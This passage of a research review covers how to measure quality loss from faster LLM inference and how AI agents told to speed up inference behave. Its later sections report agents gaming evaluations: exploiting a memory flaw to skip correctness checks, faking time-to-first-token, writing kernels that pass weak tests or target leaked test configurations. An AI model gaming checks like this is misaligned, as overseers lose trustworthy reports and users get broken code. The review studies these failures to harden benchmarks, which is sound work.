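The problem persists on large benchmarks when the loss is small. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, an 8-bit floating-point version of the 70-billion-weight Llama lost 0.20 points over about 20,000 questions. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.063, which isn't significant at the 5 per cent level, but the standard error implies a 90 per cent confidence interval for the loss of roughly 0 to 0.41 points. The researchers caution that a model that passes may still be slightly worse.

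Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses the largest acceptable difference, then calls two systems equivalent only if the data rule out anything larger. The standard procedure amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent interval lies within the chosen margin. The 8-bit model would pass with a half-point margin but fail with a quarter-point margin.

### A judge with null and positive controls

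*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), a draft study from September, makes the most direct comparison of easily computed measures with judged quality. Kaplan used an AI judge and tested it as one would test a measuring instrument. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B, and Kaplan repeated most of the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B.

There were 220 prompts: 40 requests for explanations in English, 40 in Chinese, 60 short Python functions, 40 arithmetic word problems, and 40 hard problems (27 in mathematics and 13 in programming) whose answers software could check. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 7 and was not shown which version of the model had written it.

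Kaplan sampled the unmodified model twice on every prompt and compared each accelerated version's rating with the average rating of the two samples. The two samples also serve as a null control, because they come from the same distribution and their ratings should differ by zero on average, even if the judge is biased. The measured difference on Qwen was −0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

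Lossless speculative decoding was another null control. Its output distribution should equal the original model's, so a clear difference would point to a bug. During development, this control exposed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality. In the final run, the measured difference on Qwen was +0.05.

A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass both null controls, so Kaplan added positive controls, methods already known to reduce quality. Both were forms of early exit that ran only 15 of Qwen's 28 layers and estimated the attention cache entries for the rest. One also did a refill every 16 tokens, which replaced the recent estimates with exact values. Earlier runs had shown losses of 0.59 points with refill and 1.05 without. The new losses were 1.07 and 1.67. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but the controls don't confirm that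 it measures the size of a loss accurately, because the earlier runs used temperature zero and lacked the hard problems.

Before the run, Kaplan set the equivalence margin at 0.3 points. The table gives the average change in rating for both models, and the remaining columns are for Qwen. In its first sample, the original model solved 19 mathematics problems and 8 programming tasks, and took 4.9 seconds per answer.

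| Version | Rating change, Qwen | Rating change, Llama | Mathematics solved (of 27) | Programs correct (of 13) | Same outcome as first sample (of 40) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, second sample | −0.05 | +0.09 | 15 | 7 | 31 | 4.9 |
| Speculative decoding, lossless | +0.05 | −0.14 | 18 | 8 | 31 | 5.0 |
| Speculative decoding, lenience 0.2 | −0.02 | −0.10 | 18 | 9 | 30 | 4.2 |
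| 4-bit | +0.01 | −0.10 | 18 | 6 | 35 | 3.4 |
| 3-bit | −0.70 | −1.84 | 12 | 2 | 27 | 35.2 |
| Early exit with refill | −1.07 | not tested | 6 | 0 | 19 | 5.6 |
| Early exit without refill | −1.67 | not tested | 4 | 0 | 15 | 4.7 |

The 4-bit version was equivalent to the original over all prompts, with a 95 per cent interval on Qwen from −0.10 to 0.12. The 3-bit version was clearly worse, and the same quantizer reduced quality more than twice as much on Llama as on Qwen. Early exit with refill cut the number of solved mathematics problems from 19 to 6. A second sample from the original solved 15, so chance could explain part of the drop, but not most.

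When sampled twice on each of the 40 hard problems, the unmodified Qwen reached the same outcome both times on only 31. A comparison of single answers would therefore have counted nine flips without any acceleration. The 4-bit version reached the same outcome as the original's first sample on 35 problems, more than the original's second sample did.

Kaplan's abstract slightly overstates the result in describing 4-bit as indistinguishable from the original in both English and Chinese. On Qwen's Chinese answers, the average change was −0.16, and the 90 per cent interval extends to about −0.38, beyond the margin. The results on the hard problems are also inconclusive, although the 4-bit version scored higher than the original on them.

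The lenient acceptance rule also passed, but the test was easy because the draft model was the 4-bit version. Even a rule that accepted every draft would have produced text that the judge rated as equivalent. With a much weaker draft model, a lenient rule could reduce quality more.

Sacrificing quality doesn't always make inference faster. The 3-bit version took seven times as long as the original because its software lacked a fast kernel, and early exit with refill was also slower. The 4-bit version was the fastest of all.

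### Where agreement and quality diverge

Kaplan also computed the EAR of the 3-bit version, which on Qwen was 0.95 for arithmetic, 0.84 for English explanations and 0.81 for Chinese. The judged losses were 0.09 for arithmetic, 0.46 for English, 0.84 for Python functions, 0.91 for Chinese and 1.11 for hard problems. Ranking the subjects by EAR correctly placed arithmetic as the safest and Chinese as risky, but put the rest in the wrong order. The models disagreed more often on English explanations than on the hard problems, but the hard problems lost more than twice as much. On Llama, code had an EAR of 0.86 and lost 3.11 points, the largest loss of any subject.

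Kaplan's explanation is that a different word often works equally well in an essay, while a different number in a proof is usually wrong. An earlier experiment on Qwen supports this. Kaplan replaced single tokens with plausible alternatives and checked whether the judged outcome changed. It changed for 23.3 per cent of digits and 3.3 per cent of punctuation marks, although the model's confidence was almost the same for both (99.9 and 98.9 per cent respectively).

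EAR also only weakly predicted how the ratings of individual answers changed. Its rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) with the change in rating was 0.19 on Qwen and 0.25 on Llama. The quarter of Qwen's answers with the highest EAR lost 0.46 points, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 in the other three quarters.

Perplexity failed more strikingly in a pilot, where one early-exit answer degenerated into a loop but had a perplexity of 1.151, lower than the reference answer's 1.239, because repetition is easy to predict. This failure arises when a tester computes perplexity on text that the damaged model wrote. Computing it on a fixed text avoids this failure, though errors can still cancel in the average.

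Kaplan concludes that none of the proxy metrics tracks quality well enough to replace a judge. The data support a narrower conclusion, because the comparison with EAR looks at subjects and answers within a single 3-bit method and includes only five subjects. EAR tracked quality better between methods. On Qwen, it averaged 0.95 for the 4-bit version, which the judge also preferred, while the 3-bit version reached that level only on arithmetic.

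### The case for divergence measures

Supporters of divergence measures argue first that they are more sensitive than benchmarks. Fireworks, a company that sells inference, gave an example around the release of Llama 3.1. If the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and the quantized model gives it 0.49, a benchmark counts the answer as having changed from right to wrong, while KL divergence is close to zero. In a test of four increasingly aggressive quantization schemes, Llama's MMLU score went from 67.6 per cent to 67.5, 67.7, 66.5 and 66.1. KL divergence on the prompts rose at every step, from 0.0026 to 0.0122.

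Divergence measures also need no answer key. Fireworks has the original model write answers to a varied set of prompts, then runs the quantized model over the same text and compares the probabilities. The quantized model never writes its own text, so looping can't lower its score. The method works in any language and for subjects that have no benchmark. It also needs fairly little storage. The full distributions for a million tokens of a recent Qwen model would take about 500 gigabytes, but keeping only the 60 likeliest tokens at each position takes less than half a gigabyte.

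Some fidelity measures can reveal changes that a benchmark cannot. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on yes-or-no reading questions. Both models answered "true" every time, at every precision from 16 bits to 2. Their accuracy stayed at 62.2 per cent and no answers flipped, so neither measure could have revealed any damage.

The same study compared two 4-bit formats of an 8-billion-weight Llama that take up nearly the same memory. Their MMLU scores were 32.1 and 32.2 per cent, and their shares of flips were also close, at 2.9 and 2.5 per cent. But the total variation distance from the original was 0.221 for one and 0.055 for the other. The low scores weaken this example, since guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. The format with the larger distance may be worse in ways MMLU could not measure, or it may only begin its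 answers differently.

A theorem in the paper helps explain why both are possible. Grouping tokens into answers can't increase the distance between two distributions. If one model writes "color" 90 per cent of the time and "colour" 10 per cent, and another does the reverse, their distance is 0.8. If the two spellings count as the same word, the distance is zero. A small distance therefore guarantees a small change in any classification of that token, but a large distance can leave everything a user cares about unchanged.

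There is some evidence that divergence predicts quality. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU, and GPT-4 gave lower conversation ratings to models with more flips. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026), a paper on a quantization method, calls KL divergence more dependable than perplexity or question-answering accuracy, partly because it correlates strongly with task accuracy.

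### Choosing among good versions

That correlation depends on which quantized versions of a model the comparison includes. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) compared 28 quantized versions of a 35-billion-weight Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a 24-billion-weight coding model. Across all versions, the rank correlation between KL divergence and average benchmark score was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, so a larger divergence generally meant a lower score. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for Qwen and −0.24 for Devstral, neither statistically significant.

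The researchers chose the KL cutoff for "close" so that the correlation inside it would not be significant, which makes that result partly circular. They therefore repeated the analysis on versions that kept at least 99 per cent of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. Thirteen other variants of the measurement, including perplexity and token agreement, gave similar results.

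KL divergence correlated with the number of flips even among versions close to the original (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral). It had little relation to whether the flips were gains or losses. In badly damaged models most flips are losses, so KL divergence also predicts their scores.

The study doesn't prove that KL divergence is uninformative about good versions. Each group of close versions had only 16 to 22 members, and benchmark noise would make any measure look poor when true differences are under 1 per cent. A separate test on programming problems avoids part of this difficulty. The researchers paired one quantized Qwen model with each of five others and looked only at problems that exactly one model in the pair solved. The model with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that solved it 42 to 49 per cent of the time, slightly less often than chance. All four researchers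 are affiliated with ByteShape, which made the model common to all five pairs, so independent replication would be useful.

Helcig and colleagues found a steadier relationship between KL divergence and accuracy when they added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of several models. Accuracy held steady while KL divergence was below 0.01, then declined. The two findings are compatible because adding more of one kind of noise to a model increases both divergence and damage, whereas different quantization recipes can produce the same divergence but different amounts of damage.

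### What "statistically lossless" means

Helcig and colleagues use the term "statistically lossless" for compression whose effects are hard to distinguish from the original model's random variation. They call a compressed model task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within that variation, which in practice means at least 99 per cent of the original's average score. They call it distribution-lossless if its EAR is about 0.99 or more.

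The choice of definition has a large effect on speed. A 70-billion-weight Llama met the task standard at an average of 3.59 bits per weight and the distribution standard at 6.55. Throughput per chip on chat requests was 3.7 times the original's at 3.59 bits and 2.2 times at 6.55 bits.

Neither standard is provably lossless. If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of differing, only about one in 150 answers of 500 tokens would match word for word, even with the best possible pairing of the two models' random choices. The differences may be harmless. When the researchers ran a distribution-lossless Qwen model over 6,531 tokens of text from the original model, its top choice matched 98.1 per cent of the tokens, and they found only changes of style in the rest.

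The task standard can miss a real loss on one benchmark because it averages scores. The 3.59-bit Llama kept 99.1 per cent of its mean score, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions, fell from 70.8 to 68.3 per cent. A drop that large on so many questions is unlikely to be chance.

A compressed model can also match the original's accuracy but take extra time because it writes longer answers. On school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model at 4 bits wrote 2.9 per cent more reasoning tokens than the original, and a task-lossless version wrote 2.2 per cent more, though both scored marginally higher. The distribution-lossless version wrote no more than the original. The increase is small, but tokens per second counts the extra tokens as useful output, so seconds per finished answer is a better measure of speed for models that reason at length.

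### Limits of the judge and of small models

Kaplan's judge was fairly consistent: when it rated the same answer twice, it gave the same mark 86 per cent of the time, and the two marks never differed by more than a point. Most of the noise came from the model, because a new answer to the same prompt changed the rating far more than rating the same answer again did. More prompts would therefore narrow the intervals more than a better judge would. Kaplan estimates that improving the precision from 0.11 points to 0.05 would take about 1,100 prompts.

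Consistent ratings can still be wrong. On the hard problems, Claude never gave a 6 or 7 to an answer that failed the automatic check. There was no such check for explanations in English and Chinese. The evidence there is that Kaplan reviewed 32 ratings by hand and disputed none, and that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked answers similarly, although AI judges could share a bias.

The null controls would not reveal every bias either. Fireworks points out that AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. If an acceleration method lengthened answers, a judge might favor them for it, while two samples from the original model would still score the same. This bias probably didn't affect Kaplan's 4-bit result on Qwen, where answers averaged 406 tokens, compared with 395 for the original.

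An average can also hide rare failures. A loss of 0.3 points could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that one answer in twenty has fallen from 7 to 1. The judge marked 1.8 per cent of Qwen's 4-bit answers as having lost the thread, compared with none of the original model's. That is only four answers, and lossless speculative decoding had two, so the difference may be due to chance. Developers worried about such failures would need to count them separately, using many more prompts.

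On Llama, the result for the lossless control was −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01, so it was significantly below zero but still equivalent within the margin. The loss was concentrated in the hard problems, where speculative decoding produced longer answers than ordinary decoding. Kaplan could not establish whether rounding, a bug in the code or chance caused the loss. Until the cause is known, differences of about that size between Llama versions are hard to interpret.

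Both of Kaplan's models are small, with 7 billion and 8 billion weights, and larger models usually lose less quality from rounding. The 3-bit results also apply only to one quantizer, which used no sample text to decide how to round. Helcig and colleagues compressed larger models to between 3.3 and 3.6 bits with a method that gave sensitive layers more bits, and those models kept about 99 per cent of their benchmark scores. Researchers can use Kaplan's procedure on such models, but the losses will probably differ in size.

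### What each check is fit for

The right check depends on the decision that someone has to make.

| Check | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on a fixed text | Finding severe damage quickly | Showing that mild compression is harmless |
| Token agreement | Finding where two versions start to differ | Telling a changed comma from a changed digit |
| KL divergence and EAR | Detecting change without an answer key, and discarding badly damaged versions | Choosing among versions close to the original, or predicting which subjects will suffer |
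| Paired accuracy test | Detecting a loss on questions that resemble real use | Showing that there is no loss, unless the tester sets an equivalence margin |
| AI judge with controls | Bounding the average loss on open-ended answers | Finding rare failures, or faults that the judge can't recognise |

A team could use divergence to discard damaged versions, then run the more demanding paired tests and judged evaluations on the few that remain. Kübler and colleagues suggest a way to shorten the paired test. They ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Leaving those out would nearly halve the benchmark while keeping most of the questions that flip under compression.

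These measures also differ in what happens when a team optimises them. When a model scores its own output, minimising perplexity can favour repetitive text. Optimising for a benchmark or a judge can favour answers that suit only that test. Perfectly minimising KL divergence would do no harm, because a model with zero divergence on every prompt behaves the same as the original. In practice, no lossy method reaches zero, and a team that minimises divergence on one set of sample texts can leave most of the remaining error in subjects those texts don't cover. The final comparison therefore needs prompts that weren't used during optimisation.

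## Experiments: AI agents told to make inference faster

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and act on the results. Since 2025, researchers have given such agents slow inference code and scored them on how much faster they made it, usually with some check on correctness or quality. Researchers can trace a gain in speed to its cause because they have the agent's code and often a transcript of its work.

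In an early and well-known case, the correctness check failed. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote kernels. The company reported that many of them ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the equivalent code in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Within days, outside programmers found that a kernel with one of the largest reported gains was slower than PyTorch. Sakana then retracted the affected claims and acknowledged that the agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

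### Two hours to speed up a server

*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives an agent two hours and one H100 chip to build the fastest server it can for Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The agent may install any software, quantize the weights or write its own kernels, but it may not substitute another model or pass requests to an outside service. The four tasks measure time to first token on long prompts, time per output token, requests per second with up to 64 users at once, and a combination of all three. The researchers ran 15 agents three times on each task, for 180 runs in total.

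A server's speed counts only if the server passes two gates. For the quality gate, it answers 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and must reach 95 per cent of the accuracy of a plain PyTorch server. The final questions differ from the ones the agent can practise on, so the agent can't keep trying until it passes. For the integrity gate, an AI judge reads the agent's transcript, scripts and results, looking for tricks such as canned answers.

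Of the 180 runs, 117 passed both gates. Another 23 fell below the accuracy threshold, 11 did not complete the quality test, and 18 left no working server. The judge flagged the remaining 11, or 6 per cent, for breaking the rules.

One of the flagged servers reported 118 million tokens per second, at 6.4 nanoseconds per token. An H100 can read about 21 kilobytes from memory in that time, while the model's weights occupy about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. The agent had subverted the measurement, and the model was no faster. The quality gate's threshold was 121.6 correct answers, based on the PyTorch server's 128, and the flagged server passed with 122.

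Agents in two other runs falsified the time to first token. Their servers sent a single space as soon as a request arrived and only then began to process the prompt. The benchmark recorded a wait of under 3 milliseconds, compared with 840 for the PyTorch server, although the first real word came no sooner. A quality test could not have caught this, because the model still wrote the answers. A proof that acceleration leaves the model's output distribution unchanged could not have caught it either, because such a proof does not cover how speed is measured.

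Hardware limits offer a partial check on reported speeds. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel problems from the chipmaker Nvidia, calculates the shortest time that the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth allow for each problem. If that limit is right, any result that beats it must involve an error or a trick. The Nvidia team flagged 14.5 per cent of its own agent's submissions for reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that don't serve the score's purpose. That rate is not comparable with the 6 per cent in *InferenceBench*, because *InferenceBench* counts only the final server from each run.

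Integrity judges can also be wrong. In *InferenceBench*, a manual check of 50 runs found no false accusations and one violation that the judge had missed. A second AI judge mostly agreed with the first. The two disagreed mainly on the task that scored time per output token, often about whether a server was cheating or using speculative decoding aggressively. Checking whether the server uses the standard acceptance rule could help settle such cases.

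### What a 500-question gate can miss

The server with 122 correct answers raises the question of how often the quality gate would pass a server that had become slightly worse. The PyTorch server's 128 correct answers out of 500 are an accuracy of 25.6 per cent. Suppose an agent's changes lower the model's true accuracy to 23 per cent, so that it loses about a tenth of its correct answers. If the questions are independent draws, the server will answer 115 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500 \times 0.23 \times 0.77}$, or about 9.4. Its chance of getting at least 122 right is

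$$P(X \ge 122) \approx 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{121.5 - 115}{9.4}\right) \approx 0.25$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. The damaged server therefore passes about a quarter of the time. By the same calculation, a server that had lost no accuracy would fail about a quarter of the time.

Treating the questions as independent draws overstates the noise. Both servers answer the same 500 questions at temperature zero, so, as in a paired test, only answers that flip between right and wrong affect the difference in scores. If 9 per cent of the answers flip, as in some of the tests by Kübler and colleagues, the damaged server on average loses about 29 right answers and gains 16, and it passes about one time in six. A server whose answers hardly change almost always passes, as it should.

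Few of the agents' servers were only slightly damaged. The researchers recalculated the results with thresholds from 60 to 97 per cent of the PyTorch server's accuracy. 117 runs passed both gates at every threshold up to 95 per cent, and 116 passed at 97 per cent. This implies that the 23 servers below the threshold all scored under 60 per cent of the PyTorch server's accuracy, which means an absolute accuracy below about 15 per cent. Guessing among ten options would give 10 per cent.

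The theory of quality gates predicts that an optimiser will reduce quality to the threshold and stop there. The agents mostly didn't do this, perhaps because they made large changes and tried few of them. A search that varied precision in small steps and tested hundreds of versions would probably produce more servers close to the threshold, where the noise matters most.

### A fairer baseline and hidden tests

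A speed-up is measured against the original code, so it can also mislead if that code is slower than it needs to be. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, has 250 problems in which an AI model must write a faster replacement for some PyTorch code. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five attempts at each problem and kept the fastest correct kernel. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch. After the researchers corrected two weaknesses in the rules, the same kernels averaged 0.88 times.

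The first correction was to the baseline. Recent Nvidia chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices. A PyTorch user can turn them on for 32-bit numbers by changing one setting, which makes the arithmetic slightly less precise. KernelBench timed PyTorch with the setting off, so an AI model could appear to achieve a large speed-up just by writing a kernel that used those circuits. On problems that chain several operations together, turning the setting on for PyTorch reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88. The kernels and their outputs did not change, so no test of output quality would have revealed the problem.

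The second correction was to the correctness test, which used random inputs between 0 and 1. One of GPT-5.5's kernels was for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If the input had the same shape as the test data, the kernel simply returned it. That is correct for positive numbers, so the kernel passed, with a 374-fold speed-up. In a real network, it would return negative numbers unchanged instead of setting them to zero.

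Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On problems with a single operation, these tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline lowered it further, to 0.90. Overall, the fairer baseline alone affected 21.2 per cent of the problems, the hidden tests alone affected 11.6 per cent, and both affected 2.4 per cent.

The hidden tests missed some cheats. Two AI judges examined the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. The researchers reviewed those six and classed four as cheats and two as legitimate. They did not report manually reviewing the rest, so the true number of cheats could be higher, but it is probably a small share of the kernels.

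GPT-5.5 can exceed 0.88 under other conditions. With the problems run in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chained operations. The models in these tests also wrote each kernel in one go, without seeing any results, whereas an agent could have measured its kernel and improved it. Separately, 28 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more memory at their peak than PyTorch did, which neither a speed score nor a correctness test would measure.

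### Gains that disappear under new conditions

Gallego, who derived the bound on how far feedback can inflate a score, also ran experiments in which three AI models received such feedback as they rewrote kernels over several rounds. The system kept a new version only if it scored higher on a few measured configurations. Gallego then tested the winning kernel on a configuration that the search had never measured. The 22 tasks were scientific and cryptographic calculations on an Apple chip, so the results apply to model inference only by analogy.

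In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5 per cent faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of these, it fell short of that gain on the new configuration or gave wrong results there. Gallego examined the code and sorted these failures by cause. The table gives one example for each cause, with speeds relative to the starting kernel.

| Cause of failure | Runs | Speed on measured configurations | Speed on new configuration |
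|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel tuned for the measured configurations | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong results in cases the search never measured | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong results |
| Method suited to the measured data only | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign: no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

In the two benign cases, the chip was already close to its limit on the new configuration, so even a better kernel could not run much faster. That leaves 14 of the 53 wins, or about a quarter, that depended on the test conditions. The remaining 37 carried over to the new configuration, some with large speedups. On one cryptographic task, kernels were 4.8 to 27 times as fast as the original in a number system that the search had never used.

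Some of the tuning was deliberate. In the first example in the table, the model wrote in its notes that the case it was speeding up was "the benchmark case". Another of the nine kernels contained no special code for the test, but Claude Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared routine, which made the kernel 2.1 times as fast in the measured mode and about a third as fast in another. The other mode did not appear in the model's reasoning over ten rounds. Selecting for speed was enough to favour the rewrite, because the slowdown in the unmeasured mode did not affect the score.

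Three of Gallego's task descriptions mistakenly revealed the configuration reserved for the final test. In four runs, the models wrote special code for that configuration, and the kernels passed. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the experiment, no model wrote such code. One GPT-5.5 kernel's speed on the final test fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original's. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, but the first experiment's count of 16 failures may still be too low because it treats the specially coded kernels as successes.

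If an inference benchmark's exact prompt lengths and batch sizes are public, an optimiser can likewise tune the server for only those values. The server could then return correct answers at every length and still be slow for most users.

### Correct parts that fail together

A language model runs many kernels, and a replacement that works alone may not work with the others. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked five agents to replace the expert-written kernels in current production software, from single operations to whole model layers. The agents worked for a total of 6,900 hours. Tested one at a time, 71 of their layer-level kernels were correct and at least as fast as the production versions. When the researchers also switched on each agent's own lower-level kernels, 26 of the 71 failed the correctness check.

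The researchers then installed each agent's winning kernels in 11 complete models, using two sets of kernels per agent. Only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Of the failures with a known cause, 86 per cent were software conflicts or crashes on input sizes that the kernel tests had not included. Users would notice most of these failures. A few sets of kernels passed every individual check and ran, but ruined the output, including one that made an image generator produce only textures.

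After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the remaining gains were small. Four of the agents had produced kernels that averaged 1.6 to 6.6 times production speed, depending on the agent and the type of kernel, but no agent's average speed-up in complete models was more than 1.25 times. Gaps like this arise partly because each kernel accounts for only some of a model's running time. If a kernel takes up a tenth of that time, tripling its speed makes the whole model only 7 per cent faster. The speed of language model serving changed by at most 6 per cent.

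Ranking agents by the speed of their isolated kernels was also misleading. At the layer level, Claude Code's kernels averaged 4.74 times production speed, compared with 3.05 times for KDA, which uses the same Claude model but adds planning and review. In complete models, KDA was slightly faster, averaging 1.13 times production speed to Claude Code's 1.09. More importantly, after faulty kernels were removed, all 11 models ran acceptably with KDA's kernels, but only 6 did with Claude Code's.

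Better feedback prevented many of the failures. In a second experiment, the agents wrote their layer-level kernels on top of the lower-level ones they had already finished, which made the stricter test of working in combination part of the task. The number of correct, fast layer-level kernels that passed it rose from 45 to 80.

Batch-dependent kernels can also pass ordinary correctness tests. In new runs with three kernel-writing agents, Bao and colleagues found that 67.6 per cent of the correct kernels were batch-invariant. They then added two checks to each agent's feedback. One searched the code for dependence on batch size, and the other ran the same input in different batches. The batch-invariant share rose to 91.9 per cent, and the agents kept 91.8 per cent of their average speed-up.

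The slowdown was larger on tasks where the original kernel had been batch-dependent, which suggests that the dependence had made some kernels faster. But the dependence isn't evidence of cheating, since many expert-written kernels also adapt to the batch size. The researchers compared only the kernels' numerical outputs, so their results don't show how often the differences would change a model's text.

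### Agents that improve well-tuned systems

By late 2026, agents were also improving systems that engineers had already tuned. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 16 inference tasks and 4 training tasks, using up to 32 chips. Each agent started from a configuration recommended by the developers of the serving or training software, a much stronger baseline than the plain PyTorch server in *InferenceBench*. Each agent had eight hours, and the researchers measured the result on machines the agent could not alter. Of the 130 scored results, 86 were more than 10 per cent faster and passed their quality gates. GPT-6 Astra achieved this on 16 of the 20 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.33×.

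Only nine results scored zero. Four systems failed to start properly, and four failed their quality gate. The ninth, a speech system, passed its intelligibility test, but the researchers rejected it because the agent had changed a setting that discourages repetition.

Several of the most successful changes are lossless in principle. Of the 23 submissions that used speculative decoding or a related method, 22 were more than 10 per cent faster. So were 31 of the 35 that changed how the software compiled or launched its kernels. For inference, the rules also required agents to keep the precision of the supplied weights, which ruled out the easiest way to trade quality for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests such restrictions for work whose quality is hard to measure.

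The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed, because most of the language tasks had quality gates of only 100 questions, and one had a gate of 36. For a model that gets about half of such questions right, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 questions and more than 8 with 36. The largest speed-up that Wu and colleagues highlight, 6.1 times, came from the task with the 36-question gate. Even a paired comparison could miss a loss of several points. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so the rankings are uncertain.

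Agents have also beaten specialised kernels. Wu and colleagues cite CAKE, a system in which agents improve kernels together with the compiler that translates them for the chip. On six input shapes, its kernels for a recent attention design averaged 2.05 times the speed of FlashKDA, an existing high-performance implementation. In *FastKernels*, most of the isolated kernels from four of the agents were correct and faster than the expert versions. A large speed-up from an agent may therefore be real.

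### Selection pressure in agents and in human teams

Goodhart's law suggests that agents will cheat more as they search harder, but these experiments offer only limited evidence of this. Gallego traced three sample runs round by round. Speeds on the measured and new configurations moved together until the winning kernel became specialised to the test. After that, the measured speed kept rising, but performance on the new configuration fell below the starting kernel's or the results became wrong.

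*InferenceBench* includes a more direct test, in which three agents worked for one to eight hours. Two did slightly worse with eight hours than with two. Claude Opus 4.5's average speed-up, for example, fell from 3.37 to 3.24. The researchers attribute the declines partly to more failed and invalid runs, including some that the judge flagged for reward hacking. But the standard error of the two-hour average was about 1, so chance could easily explain a drop of 0.13.

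In 92 per cent of runs in *InferenceBench*, the agents launched vLLM with at most one set of non-default options. An ordinary search program that tried different vLLM options for two hours reached an average speed-up of 11.53, compared with 8.08 for the best agent. The program selected for speed much more systematically than the agents did, but it could choose only from a list of documented settings, including quantization, so it could not send a fake first token.

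Careless engineering also caused many failures. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 to change one thing at a time, record each result and keep the last 15 minutes for validation, 11 of its 12 runs passed both gates, up from 5 without those instructions. For GPT-5.4, the number rose from 10 to 11.

Selection within an experiment can't explain every shortcut either. GPT-5.5 wrote its false ReLU kernel before seeing any test results, so it wasn't responding to feedback. It may have learned to do this in training, where developers often reward models for passing tests. The 6 per cent of flagged runs in *InferenceBench* and the 16 failures among Gallego's 53 wins therefore reflect both selection for speed and whatever tendencies the models already had.

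Those rates can't be applied to human engineers, because none of these studies gave human teams the same tasks and scores. Engineers usually have a reputation to protect, and many use the product they are speeding up, so they might notice a server that sends a space before it starts work. They also try far fewer versions than an automated search can. But they may have commercial reasons to report high speeds, and the hospitals with waiting-time targets show that people also distort measures of speed. Human review can also miss flaws, as it did when Sakana's staff published their agent's results before outsiders found the problem.

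The weaknesses in the tests also apply to human work, regardless of motive. A gate that passes a slightly damaged server one time in six will do so whether a person or an agent built the server, and a slow baseline exaggerates speed-ups by people and agents equally.

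## Benchmark rules that tie speed to output quality

MLPerf Inference, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, is the best-known public test of inference speed. Chipmakers and cloud companies submit results and advertise the good ones, so speed is a target here too. The rules show which shortcuts the organisers thought submitters might take, but they don't prove that anyone took them.

### Divisions and quality targets

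MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* describes two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs the same model as the reference implementation, so that results compare hardware or software "apples-to-apples". In the open division, submitters may retrain the model or use a different one. Dell Technologies says the version 2.1 rules let closed entries quantize the model but not retrain it. Open entries have no accuracy limit, but submitters must report their accuracy. According to Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf*, the first round's rules also barred closed entries from pruning the model, caching, or using networks tuned to the benchmark's data.

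The closed division therefore permits one common lossy method, quantization, and sets a minimum quality score to limit the damage. The minimum is usually 99 per cent of the reference model's score at 16 or 32 bits, and some benchmarks have a second category with a minimum of 99.9 per cent. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, MLCommons' table for version 5.1 gives a reference accuracy of 81.91 per cent on 4,388 questions. A system passes at 81.09 per cent, or about 36 fewer correct answers than the reference.

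With that many questions, the gate separates good systems from slightly damaged ones fairly well. If the questions are independent draws, a system whose true accuracy is 2 points below the reference passes about 3 per cent of the time, while one that has lost no accuracy passes about 92 per cent of the time. The 500-question gate in *InferenceBench* is much less reliable at telling them apart.

Results for the current round, version 6.1, appeared in September 2026. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists the same targets for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 2 70B in this round as MLCommons published for version 5.1. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), Nvidia's software optimisations had raised performance by up to 1.6 times since version 6.0. The accuracy requirement rules out a large drop in benchmark accuracy as the source of that gain.

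### The Llama 2 70B gate

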